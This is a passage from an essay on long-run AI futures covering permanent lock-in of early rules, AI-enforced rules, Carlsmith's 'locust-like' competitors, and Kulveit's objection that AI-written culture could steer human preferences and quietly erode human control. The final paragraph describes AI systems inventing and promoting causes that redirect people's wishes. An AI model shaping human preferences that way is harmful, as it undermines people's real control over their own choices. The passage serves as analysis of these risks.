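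An early rule could become permanent, whether it is good or bad. A defender could reply that no treaty lasts for a million years, and that someone with enough force will eventually rewrite any rule, which has been true of every human institution so far. But how much force each side has later will depend on what it received under the early rule, so a side that did badly may never be strong enough to change it. AI systems could also enforce a rule for much longer than any human police force, because they can copy their instructions exactly and don't retire.

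Values may matter as well as speed. Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) raises a worry about "locust-like" rivals. The strategy-stealing argument suggests that good people could expand as fast as the locusts and do good with the proceeds afterwards. This works if their scruples require them to give up little. Leaving Earth alone, for example, would mean giving up only a tiny part of the sun's light, plus whatever delay it caused at the start.

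Some scruples are a greater disadvantage because they apply wherever the expansion goes. Suppose that the fastest way to settle a planet is to create billions of digital workers who suffer, and that decent settlers refuse to do it. Their refusal slows them on every planet they settle, like the team with the permanent 5% handicap. If they created such workers to compete, the suffering would already have happened by the time they were rich enough to be kind. They could agree with the other settlers to ban the practice, but an institution would have to enforce the agreement, probably from an early date.

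Kulveit raised the further objection that defences relying mainly on economics ignore where people's preferences come from. An owner's AI may serve her faithfully while other AI systems write most of the books, songs and arguments that shape what her children want. Her granddaughter could inherit the whole fortune and a perfectly loyal AI, then tell it to give everything to a cause that AI systems had invented and promoted. In Greenblatt's terms, a human would have decided how to spend the profits, but it is much less clear that the original owner would think her family had kept control.
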